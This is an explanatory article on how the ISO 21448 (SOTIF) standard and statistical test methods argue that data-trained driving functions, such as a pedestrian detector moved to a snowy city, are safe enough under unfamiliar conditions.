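# Driving systems trained on limited data: how SOTIF validation argues for safety on unfamiliar roads

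## The problem of limited driving data and what the SOTIF standard requires

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) covers road-vehicle systems that work exactly as built but still create danger, because the specification left something out or the technology cannot handle the driving conditions. The international standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards from such shortcomings. SOTIF matters more now that carmakers train much of their driving software on recorded data, since recordings never include everything a car will encounter.

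Suppose a supplier builds a pedestrian detector from several months of daytime driving recorded in a city where it never snows. It pays people to draw a box around every pedestrian in the images and trains a neural network on the result. The network finds 99% of the pedestrians in images the supplier set aside for testing. A carmaker then proposes to use it in another city, where snow lies on the streets for three months a year.

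### What the training data and the test score leave out

A neural network of this kind uses millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an image into a list of boxes. To train it, engineers run it on a labelled image, measure how far its boxes lie from those that people drew, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. They repeat this over the whole collection of images many times, and never write down what a pedestrian looks like. A learned driving function is any part of a driving system whose behaviour comes from data in this way, whether it perceives the surroundings, predicts how other road users will move, plans the car's path or does all three.

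The test score is an average, and its make-up explains most of the trouble. Sort the pedestrians in the test images by the condition in which they appear. The overall miss rate is then

M = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

where pₖ is the share of pedestrians who appear under condition k, and mₖ is the share of those whom the detector misses. Say the test set holds 10,000 pedestrians, 50 of them under open umbrellas. A detector that misses all 50, along with 50 of the others, has a miss rate of 1%. One that finds every umbrella carrier and is otherwise identical has a miss rate of 0.5%. Half a percentage point is all that separates a detector which fails completely in the rain from one which does not. And a condition with a share of zero, as snow has here, adds nothing to M however bad the detector is at it.

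Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those met in use. In the formula, snow's share rises from zero to perhaps a tenth of all encounters, so the total now depends on a miss rate that nobody has measured. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a comparable shift, from day to night, using a European street dataset in which labelled day images far outnumber night ones. One detector had a baseline miss rate of 20% on night images, averaged over several settings of its alarm threshold. Training on either the full set of real night images or a mixture of artificial night images and fewer real ones lowered this rate to 14%, which still left about one pedestrian in seven undetected by that measure.

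Averages also hide which road users the errors affect. In the night images that *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reproduces, the detector still finds a nearby vehicle but misses pedestrians and buses around it. These are a few selected images, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. *When and How Severely* (2026), which studies learned path planners under sensor noise, argues that two disturbances with the same average error should get different safety ratings if one causes mostly slight deviations and the other causes severe ones.

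Snow is easier to anticipate than situations in the long tail, such as a person on a sledge, a costume parade or a mattress on the carriageway. Each kind of situation is rare, but together they make up a real share of driving. If there were 1,000 such kinds and each occurred once in a million kilometres on average, a car would meet one of them about every 1,000 kilometres. A supplier who recorded 100,000 kilometres could expect to capture about 95 of the kinds, and a car in service would still meet one of the other 905 roughly every 1,100 kilometres. These figures are invented, and real situations are not equally rare, but the arithmetic shows how a large recording effort can leave the frequency of surprises almost unchanged.

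Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of this problem also applies to hand-written software, because developers cannot foresee every situation that a vehicle will encounter over its lifetime. A detector built from explicit rules would also have to work in the second city. On their account, learning adds dependence on a dataset and makes the result opaque. An engineer can read a rule and notice that it assumes a dark road surface, but nobody can find that assumption by reading millions of parameters.

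### Who drives, where, and in which scenario

The risk from a system missing a pedestrian depends on whether a human is also watching the road. The usual scale of driving automation runs from level 0 to level 5. At levels 1 and 2 (driver assistance), the system steers, controls speed or does both, while a human monitors the road throughout. From level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task under stated conditions and is called an automated driving system (ADS). A level 3 system may still rely on a user who is ready to take over. A level 4 system must handle problems without a user's help, typically by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition such as a safe stop.

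Those stated conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day, form the operational design domain (ODD) for which the maker specifies the system. Only a level 5 system has no such limits. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified", which matters for learned functions. If the supplier specifies "urban roads, daylight, all weather", the ODD includes snow even though the training data contain none. The detector may therefore handle a much narrower range of conditions than the ODD states.

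Engineers describe what happens within an ODD as scenarios. A scenario is a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events, where each scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it. Scenarios can be written at three levels of detail. A functional scenario uses only words, such as "A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van while snow is falling." A logical scenario adds ranges, such as the car travelling at 20 to 50 km/h and the pedestrian appearing 10 to 60 metres ahead. A concrete scenario fixes those values, for example at 38 km/h and 24 metres, so that a test team can run it. With five parameters of ten values each, one functional scenario yields 100,000 concrete ones.

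### Why a standard on faults was not enough

Before ISO 21448, carmakers already had a safety standard for electronics, the ISO 26262 series. It covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. These include random hardware failures, such as a broken sensor element, and systematic failures, such as a programming error. But when the detector first encounters snow, the camera may deliver a clean image and the processor may compute exactly the function that the supplier trained, yet the network may return no box for a woman in a pale coat in front of a snowbank. A fault analysis would not catch this miss because nothing has malfunctioned, and the older series, as ISO puts it, "assumes that the intended functionality is safe".

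ISO concedes that one could interpret such a shortcoming as a systematic fault, but replies that the countermeasures differ. In the example, a second processor protects against the failure of the first, but a second copy of the same network will miss the same woman. For sensors, the border between the two standards is not perfectly sharp. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns a photodetector that has lost sensitivity to ISO 26262, and the scattering of light by airborne particles to ISO 21448. It places a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which then condenses, at the intersection of the two.

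The newer standard's central term is functional insufficiency, a shortcoming that can lead to hazardous behaviour without any fault. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the developers asked for. ISO's example is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omitted it. Similarly, the detector's labelling instructions might define pedestrians as people on foot, so that annotators never drew a box around a child on a sledge. A performance insufficiency is a limit of the technology, such as the detector's weakness with pale figures on pale ground. The distinction affects the repair, since adding more images labelled under the same instructions would not teach the detector to recognise the child on the sledge. The distinction tends to blur in learned functions, because the labelled recordings serve as much of the specification.

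An insufficiency may have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a feature of a scenario that sets off the system's hazardous reaction. For the woman at the snowbank, it is the low contrast between her coat and the background. ISO calls the missing box an output insufficiency because it concerns only one element. If a laser scanner detects her and the car brakes, the missing box does not lead to hazardous behaviour. If the scanner also performs poorly in falling snow, the two shortcomings combine into hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, which drives on. Harm occurs only if she is in the car's path and whoever could intervene fails to do so. Misuse can contribute in two ways. A driver who switches on the system outside its ODD may create a triggering condition, while one who has fallen asleep at level 2 does not trigger the hazardous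 behaviour but removes the last chance to control it.

### The four areas

Whether a scenario is hazardous is one matter, and whether the developers know about it is another. The standard combines the two and sorts all scenarios relevant to a system's use into four areas. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list them as follows:

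| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Whether a scenario is "hazardous" depends on the system, and whether it is "known" depends on what the developers know. The snowbank, for example, is hazardous for a car with one camera but may be harmless for a car with a thermal sensor. A scenario can therefore move to a different area when the system or the developers' knowledge changes, even if the street stays the same.

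A hazardous scenario, such as a pale coat in snow, moves from Area 3 (unknown) to Area 2 (known) when somebody thinks of it or a test car meets it. Improving the system then moves it to Area 1, if the improvement works. Taking snow out of the ODD removes the scenario from permitted use, although the car may still drive into a snow shower. Improvements can also introduce hazards. Retraining the network on snow images changes parameters throughout the network, and a scenario that it used to handle may become hazardous without anyone noticing. New scenarios also arise on the road, as when a new kind of electric scooter appears.

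Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point to the standard's caution that the size of each of the four areas represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Diagrams of the areas easily obscure this distinction. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a developer can move a thousand rare scenarios out of Area 3 and reduce risk less than by finding one common scenario. A count of discovered scenarios is therefore weak evidence on its own.

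### From specification to monitoring in operation

Clauses 5 to 13 of the standard set out the work, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarizes them. The work starts with specification and design, where the carmaker describes what the function should do, its ODD, its sensors and architecture, and any known limits. The detector has a public counterpart in SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator and uses a learned detector. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK's development and gives the complete safety argument for the learned part.

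Next, the carmaker identifies hazards, meaning dangerous things the whole vehicle could do. Here they include failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking hard for one who is not there. The carmaker can exclude a behaviour from further analysis only if every hazard it could produce is either generally controllable or harmless. Phantom braking cannot be excluded, because a following car may hit the braking car from behind. The analysis must also cover situations outside the ODD.

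For the behaviours that remain, the carmaker sets acceptance criteria, which specify how much residual risk (the risk left after all safety measures) is reasonable. ISO defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable under society's valid moral concepts, which does not give a number. Betschinske and colleagues list the principles that developers use to get one. The risk may have to be as low as reasonably practicable, small compared with the natural death rate, outweighed by the harm that the system prevents, or no greater than that of a comparable system already in use. The standard's worked example is phantom braking, where the system brakes without cause. If the vehicles in a country travel M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, one collision happens every B = M/A kilometres, and phantom braking must not happen more than once every B kilometres. Using the upper bound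 for M and the lower bound for A makes this requirement as strict as the statistics allow. The requirement is also strict because it counts every phantom braking event, and many of these do not lead to a collision.

Developers then search for functional insufficiencies and their triggering conditions. They examine the planning software, the sensors and actuators, and the foreseeable kinds of misuse, and they can draw on accident data and field experience. The standard requires them to account for dependence between triggering conditions and exposure to danger, which often share a cause. Suppose that it snows during 5% of driving time and that a pedestrian is walking in the roadway during 1% of it. If the two were independent, they would occur together 0.05% of the time. But people walk in the road when snow blocks the pavements, and if the 1% rises to 10% during snowfall, the true figure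 is 0.5%, ten times higher.

If the risk is too high, the carmaker modifies the function. It can improve the system by retraining it on snow images or adding a sensor. It can also restrict the system's use, for instance by excluding snowfall from the ODD, but this helps only if the car can tell that it is snowing. If there is a driver, the system can also be designed to hand over control. Each of these changes alters the specification, so the carmaker repeats the whole sequence, starting from the new specification.

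Once the design looks achievable, the carmaker draws up a verification and validation strategy. It chooses test methods that sufficiently cover the relevant scenarios and translates each acceptance criterion into one or more validation targets, which are the test results that will show the criterion is met. A target might be an endurance run of a set number of hours or a set distance without hazardous behaviour, derived from the criterion by a short statistical calculation.

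Engineers first evaluate the known scenarios. They test sensing, planning and actuation separately and then the integrated vehicle, and they check that the probability of the known hazardous scenarios stays within the validation targets. For this check, they need to know how often each scenario occurs on real roads. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, conclude that only data from customers' own cars can provide representative frequencies. They are arguing for a project built on such data, but it is hard to see where else the frequencies would come from.

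The carmaker must show "with sufficient confidence" that the residual risk from unknown scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. Recommended ways to do this include exploratory driving on real roads, long-term fleet tests and systematic or random variation of scenario parameters. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) identifies a weakness in the standard, which suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but provides no method or metric for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. The developer therefore has to choose how to meet this quantitative requirement.

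Release follows a review of all the documents produced so far and an argument that the carmaker has achieved SOTIF. The last clause covers operation and requires the carmaker to define, before release, a process for monitoring cars in the field, for example by recording emergency reactions, unexpected takeovers by drivers and stops in a minimal risk condition. A newly found triggering condition or a change in traffic rules can reopen the risk evaluation. Nolte and colleagues add that in severe cases a good safety culture means grounding the fleet until the problem is solved.

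### Two editions and a revision

The first version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was published in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard. It covered emergency braking and driver assistance at levels 1 and 2, and noted that higher levels might need additional measures. It used the term "triggering events", and its clauses did not extend past release. Its clause on hazards ended with the choice of a validation target, where the current text has acceptance criteria. Later versions separated how safe a system must be (the acceptance criteria) from the test that shows it (the validation target). ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft put to a vote between January and April 2021, already extended the scope to level 5 and included a clause on operation.

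The full standard, which is 181 pages long, replaced the 2019 document in June 2022. It covers hazards caused by insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, but ISO/PAS 8800 now gives detailed guidance on AI in vehicles, and the American standard UL 4600 covers the safety case for vehicles without a human driver. DIN, the German standards institute, gives 14 October 2025 as the start of work on a second edition in *Road vehicles*. A working draft entered study on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The second edition's stated scope matches the 2022 edition's word for word, and the 2022 edition applies until the new one is published.

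### Scenarios that nobody has listed

Suppose that the carmaker has done everything in these clauses. It has a list of several hundred triggering conditions, including snow and pale coats, with a passed test for each, and a log of long test drives in the second city without a missed pedestrian. Its coverage, the share of listed conditions that it has tested, is 100%. Completeness is the degree to which the list includes what happens on real roads, and full coverage of an incomplete list does nothing to reduce Area 3. The test drives do not depend on a list, because any hazardous behaviour counts, whatever its cause. But they are a finite sample from a long tail, and they support a claim only about roads and seasons like those on which they took place. The assumption that new roads would be like the old ones already failed when the detector left the first city. The carmaker must still write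 a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptably low. The difficulty is to support that claim with finite data when nobody has listed the scenarios it covers.

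## What test driving can prove statistically

How much a test drive can show about unlisted scenarios depends mainly on the distance driven. Annex C of ISO 21448 has a formula for this distance, and Betschinske and colleagues trace the formula to *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997).

### The zero-failure rule

Assume that hazardous events occur at a constant average rate of R per kilometre, that one event makes another neither more nor less likely, and that two never coincide. The number of events in d kilometres then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k events is

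P(k) = e^(−Rd) (Rd)^k / k!

For k = 0 this reduces to e^(−Rd). Let A be the highest acceptable rate. A car whose true rate lies above A has a chance of less than e^(−Ad) of finishing the drive without an event. The carmaker chooses α, the largest chance it will tolerate of passing such a car by luck, sets e^(−Ad) equal to α and solves for the distance:

d = −ln(α) / A

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), −ln(α) is about 3.0, so the car must drive about three times the average distance between events at the limit without an event. The standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level. Its example uses 67%, which requires 1.1 times that average distance and lets a car exactly at the limit pass one time in three.

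*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, applies nearly the same rule to road deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives the distance cars would have to drive without a death, which is 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test cars covered only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that ten thousand cars could drive the distance in six weeks. But a company seldom has that many cars on the road before release, and the crash records of robotaxi fleets come too late to justify the release.

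The latest official figures barely change the result. *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at an estimated 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, which gives 303 million miles. But first-quarter rates can be lower than full-year rates. In 2014, the rate was also 0.99 for January to March and 1.08 for the whole year, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*.

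Claims about less severe events can be tested with far less driving. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. For reported crashes, 1.6 million miles without one would be enough. But such a test supports a claim about deaths only if the ratio of deaths to crashes is the same for the automated car as for human drivers. The ratio would be different for a car that handles ordinary traffic gently but drives at full speed into something it does not recognise.

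The rule also fails many cars that are safer than the limit. A car at the limit passes 5% of the time, as intended, but one twice as safe passes only 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe still fails about a quarter of the time. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a car is worse than human drivers.

### What one failure does

If somebody dies after 200 million miles, the car has failed the zero-failure test. A carmaker can allow for one death by planning a longer test from the start, rather than by extending a failed one. The test must then cover the distance d at which the probability of at most one death is 5%, so that e^(−Ad)(1 + Ad) = 0.05. This gives 435 million miles, or 578 million if the test allows two deaths.

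The carmaker has to plan the length of the test before driving begins. Suppose it aims for 275 million miles without a death, but extends the drive to 435 million if there has been exactly one. A car whose true death rate is exactly at the acceptable limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Every further extension raises it more. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending the standard's test. After a hazardous event, depending on its severity, the carmaker has to modify the system and begin a new test. Littlewood and Wright start from a similar practice for safety-critical software, where developers must find and remove the fault behind any failure during testing. This is hard to do for a learned driving function, since there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The supplier retrains the network instead, and the miles already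 driven were a test of the previous version.

Trained test drivers make events harder to count because they usually take over before anything happens, and the developer must then work out whether the car would have crashed. Automatic monitors that intervene create the same problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. A claim of "no events in 275 million miles" may therefore depend on many judgements, made by simulation, about what would have happened without the intervention.

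Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a realistic test, in which failures are expected, would require. If the car's death rate is close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% with 95% confidence requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If the car is 20% safer than human drivers, showing this with 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test succeeds takes about 11 billion miles, or five centuries of driving for the hundred cars. If it is 5% safer, the test takes 215 billion miles.

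Sequential testing at least avoids the restart. In this method, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester compares two hypotheses continuously as the miles accumulate. Let the car's death rate be either the limit A or a tenth of it. After d miles and k deaths, the data are

L = 0.1^k × e^(0.9Ad)

times as probable under the better rate as under the limit. Every mile without a death raises L a little, and every death divides it by ten. To keep the chance of passing a car at the limit to 5%, and of failing the better car to 20%, the tester passes the car when L reaches 16 and fails it when L falls to 0.21. At the 2013 death rate, a car without a death passes after 283 million miles, slightly later than under the zero-failure rule. Each death adds 235 million miles, and a death within the first 76 million ends the test.

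The benefit is that testing can continue after a failure, but this depends on setting both hypotheses at or below the acceptable failure rate. Betschinske and colleagues found that a 2024 method by Almasri, Fan and Mudunuri instead compares a barely acceptable system with a worse one. This shortens the test drive but doesn't guarantee that unacceptable systems will rarely pass.

### Where the limit comes from

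Because d is inversely proportional to the acceptance criterion A, a limit ten times as strict needs ten times the distance. To show that its cars are ten times as safe as human drivers, a carmaker would need to drive them 2.75 billion miles without a death.

ISO 21448 names several principles for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and each needs different data. A positive risk balance needs an estimate of the harm the system prevents. GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall") needs the risk of a comparable existing system, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) needs the natural death rate, and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") needs a study of which further safety measures are feasible.

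The standard's phantom-braking example bases its limit on the rate of rear-end collisions but does not name the principle behind that choice. Betschinske and colleagues read it as a positive risk balance, because emergency braking exists to prevent such collisions. In an invented country where vehicles travel 700 billion kilometres a year and have 350,000 rear-end collisions, the limit would be one unintended braking per 2 million kilometres. Showing at 95% confidence that a system meets it would take 6 million kilometres of driving without an unintended braking. The standard also allows for a safety factor, which lengthens the test, and for a correction for rear-end collisions that followed justified braking. The limit is too strict because it counts harmless brakings. It is also too lenient because it compares unintended brakings with all rear-end collisions, and no real system prevents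 all of those.

The carmaker can remove some of the strictness by estimating how often the behaviour leads to harm. If H is the acceptable rate of harm, the acceptable rate of the behaviour is

H / (P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity))

The three terms are the probability that someone is in a position to be harmed, the probability that nobody can then avert the accident, and the probability that the result is severe enough to count. If a car is following closely in 20% of unintended brakings, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those cases, and every collision counts, then one unintended braking in 50 causes harm. The required test distance falls from 6 million kilometres to 120,000. This reduction depends entirely on those percentages, which can also depend on the system itself, since a car that tends to brake late or keep short gaps changes the situations in which its errors occur.

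The human benchmark also varies. At the 1994 US death rate of 1.73 per 100 million miles, the test would have required only 173 million miles. The 2013 rate includes motorcyclists, who died at about 20 times the average rate, so excluding them would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test. The safety engineer Philip Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, such as by comparing driving in easy conditions with an average that includes dangerous ones. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025), he adds that a good average can conceal concentrations of risk. For example, a car could pass a test on total deaths while killing more pedestrians than human drivers do.

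### Counting encounters instead of kilometres

Many hazards need a trigger. A car cannot fail to brake for a pedestrian unless a pedestrian is there. Annex C therefore allows the carmaker to split the rate:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of triggers × probability of failure per trigger

Suppose the limit is one failure per 100 million kilometres, the trigger occurs every 10,000 kilometres, and the carmaker knows this frequency exactly. The car may then fail in at most one of every 10,000 encounters. By the zero-failure rule, the carmaker needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure, which is 3.0 divided by 1/10,000.

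Testing 30,000 such encounters provides the same evidence as driving 300 million kilometres, because that distance contains 30,000 of them. But the carmaker can stage the encounters on a test track and, at 100 a day, finish in 300 days. In ordinary driving, a car spends nearly all its time without meeting one.

The carmaker must also estimate the trigger rate, and it can split the permitted 5% error between the two estimates. If it records 100 triggers in a million kilometres, the true rate could be as high as 122 per million kilometres at 97.5% confidence. That leaves 2.5% error for the estimate based on encounters. The requirement rises to about 45,000 encounters, which is still feasible.

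Choosing what to stage is harder. A test track can reproduce a narrow trigger, such as a pedestrian in a pale coat in front of a snowbank, but the result covers only that hazard. A broad trigger, such as "a pedestrian is present", includes cases that nobody has listed. The 30,000 staged pedestrians must then vary in clothing, posture and weather as much as those the car will meet, and the test team would have to know that variety to reproduce it. Splitting the rate shortens the wait for triggers but does not uncover the unknown scenarios of Area 3.

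### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues rated ten approaches to shortening test drives, and they call the ratings subjective. The supplier Continental funded the work and employed some of the team. Continental pays for test driving, so the team's scepticism about these approaches goes against the company's interest. The table shows whether they think each approach keeps the result valid and whether it is ready to use.

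| Approach | How it saves driving | Validity | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the acceptance criterion | Allows for events that cause no harm | Neutral to good | Good |
| Splitting the hazardous behaviour | Measures triggers and failures separately | Neutral to good | Neutral to good |
| Redundancy | Tests independent channels separately | Neutral | Good |
| Lower certainty | Accepts less confidence or a smaller margin | Poor | Good |
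| Sequential testing | Continues after a failure | Neutral | Good |
| Bayesian statistics | Uses knowledge from before the test | Poor to good | Poor to good |
| High-yield routes | Seeks out difficult roads | Poor | Poor |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses | Poor to good | Neutral |
| Virtual test drives | Replays old recordings | Neutral | Poor |
| Scenario-based testing | Runs selected situations | Neutral | Neutral |

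The saving from redundant sensors can shrink quickly if they fail in the same conditions. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. But if all the misses occur in snow, which accounts for 1% of encounters, each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians in snow. Even if the misses in snow are independent of each other, both sensors then miss the same person once in a million encounters, which is 100 times as often.

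Importance sampling can correct for testing on high-yield routes by weighting each result according to how common its conditions are in ordinary driving. Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had applied it to test drives on real roads. Replaying old recordings is already common when only the software changes, but new or relocated sensors would have recorded different data. Results from scenario-based tests do not convert directly into kilometres, and checking that the scenarios cover real traffic again requires driving data. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten approaches can fully replace driving on real roads. That seems right for this purpose, because every substitute needs real driving to show that it matches road conditions.

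Extreme value analysis uses near-collisions to estimate how often collisions happen, so it can work with little data. The analyst measures how close each encounter came to a collision, for example by the smallest time gap between two cars, and fits a curve to the most dangerous few. If gaps under 1 second occur every 1,000 kilometres and gaps under half a second every 10,000, a simple exponential curve gives one collision, a gap of zero, every 100,000. A few tens of thousands of kilometres would then be enough to estimate a collision rate that is very hard to measure by counting collisions over that distance. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson obtained collision estimates from ordinary driving data that agreed with traffic statistics, with much less driving than the zero-failure rule requires. The results depended strongly on how they measured closeness.

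A more basic doubt for learned functions is whether collisions are extreme cases of the process that produces near misses, as the method assumes. A detector that otherwise works well may fail to detect a person on a sledge without a series of increasingly close calls beforehand. The curve would describe the car's ordinary misjudgements of distance and speed and could miss that failure.

### What a carmaker may believe before the test

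A car that passes a test at 95% confidence can still have much less than a 95% chance of being acceptable. If 90 out of 100 car designs are just worse than the limit and the other 10 are ten times as safe, about 4.5 of the bad designs and 7.4 of the good ones would pass, so 38% of those that pass would be bad. Bayesian statistics accounts for how common bad designs are by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test, and updating it with the result.

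Nobody can justify a complete prior for a new car, and when failures are rare the answer depends heavily on it. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states only a probability θ that the death rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, together with a floor below which no car can go. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence. When there has been no death, that prior places the whole of θ exactly at the goal and all the doubt just above the required limit p. After n miles, the confidence that the limit is met is

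θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Zhao and colleagues set p, the highest acceptable death rate per mile, at the 2013 rate for human drivers, and set the goal at a hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its rate is no higher than p, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. RAND's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

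The reduction of 206 million miles comes entirely from the belief that the car is probably a hundred times as safe as a human driver. The paper suggests that this belief could be based on experience with similar systems and on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Relying on such a subsystem is reasonable if it only has to bring the car to a stop, but harder to accept if it needs a learned detector to determine when to stop. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a neutral prior until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge into numbers. With a flat prior, the Bayesian calculation gives the same distance as the standard's formula.

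One death greatly increases the mileage needed. The most sceptical assessor can now suppose that a good car would be so close to perfect that a death was almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the car is bad. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at one death per 10^15 miles. On that assumption, the assessor who needed 69 million miles now needs about 1.6 billion in total. For a stricter limit of about 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculate 3.9 billion miles after one death, compared with 1.15 billion with a flat prior.

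Confidence in a safety monitor also depends on whether the log records the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log records one error but not its type, a finite number of further successes restores the assessor's confidence. If the log records the type, an assessor with the same overall prior knowledge can suppose that good monitors almost never make that kind of error. Confidence then drops to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. Preventing this requires separate evidence of how rare each type of error can be in a good monitor. Without that evidence, the less detailed log gives a more reassuring result for the same monitor, so a carmaker cannot make a claim conservative just by reporting total failures.

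### Independent events, representative routes, unchanged cars and roads

All these distances assume that events are independent. But a sudden change in driving conditions can cause a run of mistakes, as Salako and Zhao (2022) point out in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Suppose a car is exactly at the 2013 limit, so it should cause three deaths on average in 275 million miles. If those deaths come five at a time, in rare ice storms, the test contains 0.6 fatal storms on average, and the car has a 55% chance of passing, compared with 5% if the deaths were independent.

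Salako and Zhao let the assessor include doubt about independence in the calculation. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but that an assessor who starts with too little confidence should not test at all, because a long run of successes would eventually lower that confidence. In some cases, a few failures leave the assessor more confident than no failures would. A plausible reason is that isolated failures are evidence against clustering, while an unbroken run of successes is not.

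The test route must also match the conditions the car will meet in service. Suppose snow makes up 10% of driving in service, and a car at the limit has all its fatal accidents in snow. If the test drive has only 1% snow, the expected number of deaths falls from 3 to 0.3, and the car passes 74% of the time. A route planner can correct for snow because weather records show how common it is. No such records exist for conditions that nobody has identified, and a longer drive on the same streets may never encounter them.

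Software rarely stays the same long enough to complete the RAND distance. A hundred cars driving around the clock cover 420,000 miles a week, so with weekly updates each version would complete about 1/650 of it. Koopman holds that every update or change in the surroundings could invalidate the experience before it. Zhao and colleagues offer a partial answer. If an unchanging safety subsystem catches most of the learned part's errors, the overall rate may stay roughly constant as the learned part changes. They concede that new versions also change which errors the subsystem has to catch.

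They also calculated how many more test miles a new version, or a move to a new city, would require. If the car has completed its 69 million miles in the first city and the assessor is certain that the second is no more dangerous for it, no more miles are needed. At 99% certainty, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the first city required, because the assessor's strong initial belief concerned only the first city. The carmaker whose pedestrian detector has never encountered snow would find even 80% hard to defend.

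## Estimating how much the data have missed

Recordings contain some evidence of what they have missed. If the recording cars were still meeting new kinds of scene on their last day, they would probably have met more on the next. Statisticians can use counts of these new kinds to estimate how much is missing. Learning theorists instead try to put an upper bound on a network's error on new inputs, without identifying which kinds of scene the data left out.

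### What learning theory guarantees

A generalisation bound limits how far a network's true error rate, over all the inputs it could receive, may exceed its error rate on a sample. If a finished detector is tested on n new, independent cases, a standard bound puts its true miss rate at most √(3.0/(2n)) above the measured rate, with 95% confidence. For a detector that missed 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, the measured rate is 1% and the upper limit on the true rate is 2.2%. An exact calculation lowers that limit to about 1.2%.

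Bounds that rely on the training images need a further allowance because the network has already been fitted to those images. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) describes the general form of these bounds, known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds. With high probability, the gap between the true error and the error on the sample stays below a term that reflects the complexity of the learning method. For a long time, this term was so large for neural networks that the bounds allowed an error rate of 100%. The first bounds to do better came from studying how training arrives at the network's parameters.

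All of this assumes that future images come from the same distribution as the sample, which stops being true when the detector moves to the snowy city. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped that assumption. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patch of an image contains a pedestrian, they proved that

error in the new city ≤ error in the old city + ½d + λ

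Any two detectors of the kind under study disagree with each other at some rate in each city, and ½d is the largest difference between the two cities' rates over all possible pairs of detectors. A developer can estimate d from unlabelled pictures by training another network to tell the two cities apart. If the network can do this easily, d is large. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single detector of this kind could achieve in both cities. If λ is large, no detector of this kind works well in both, and training in the first city cannot be expected to produce one.

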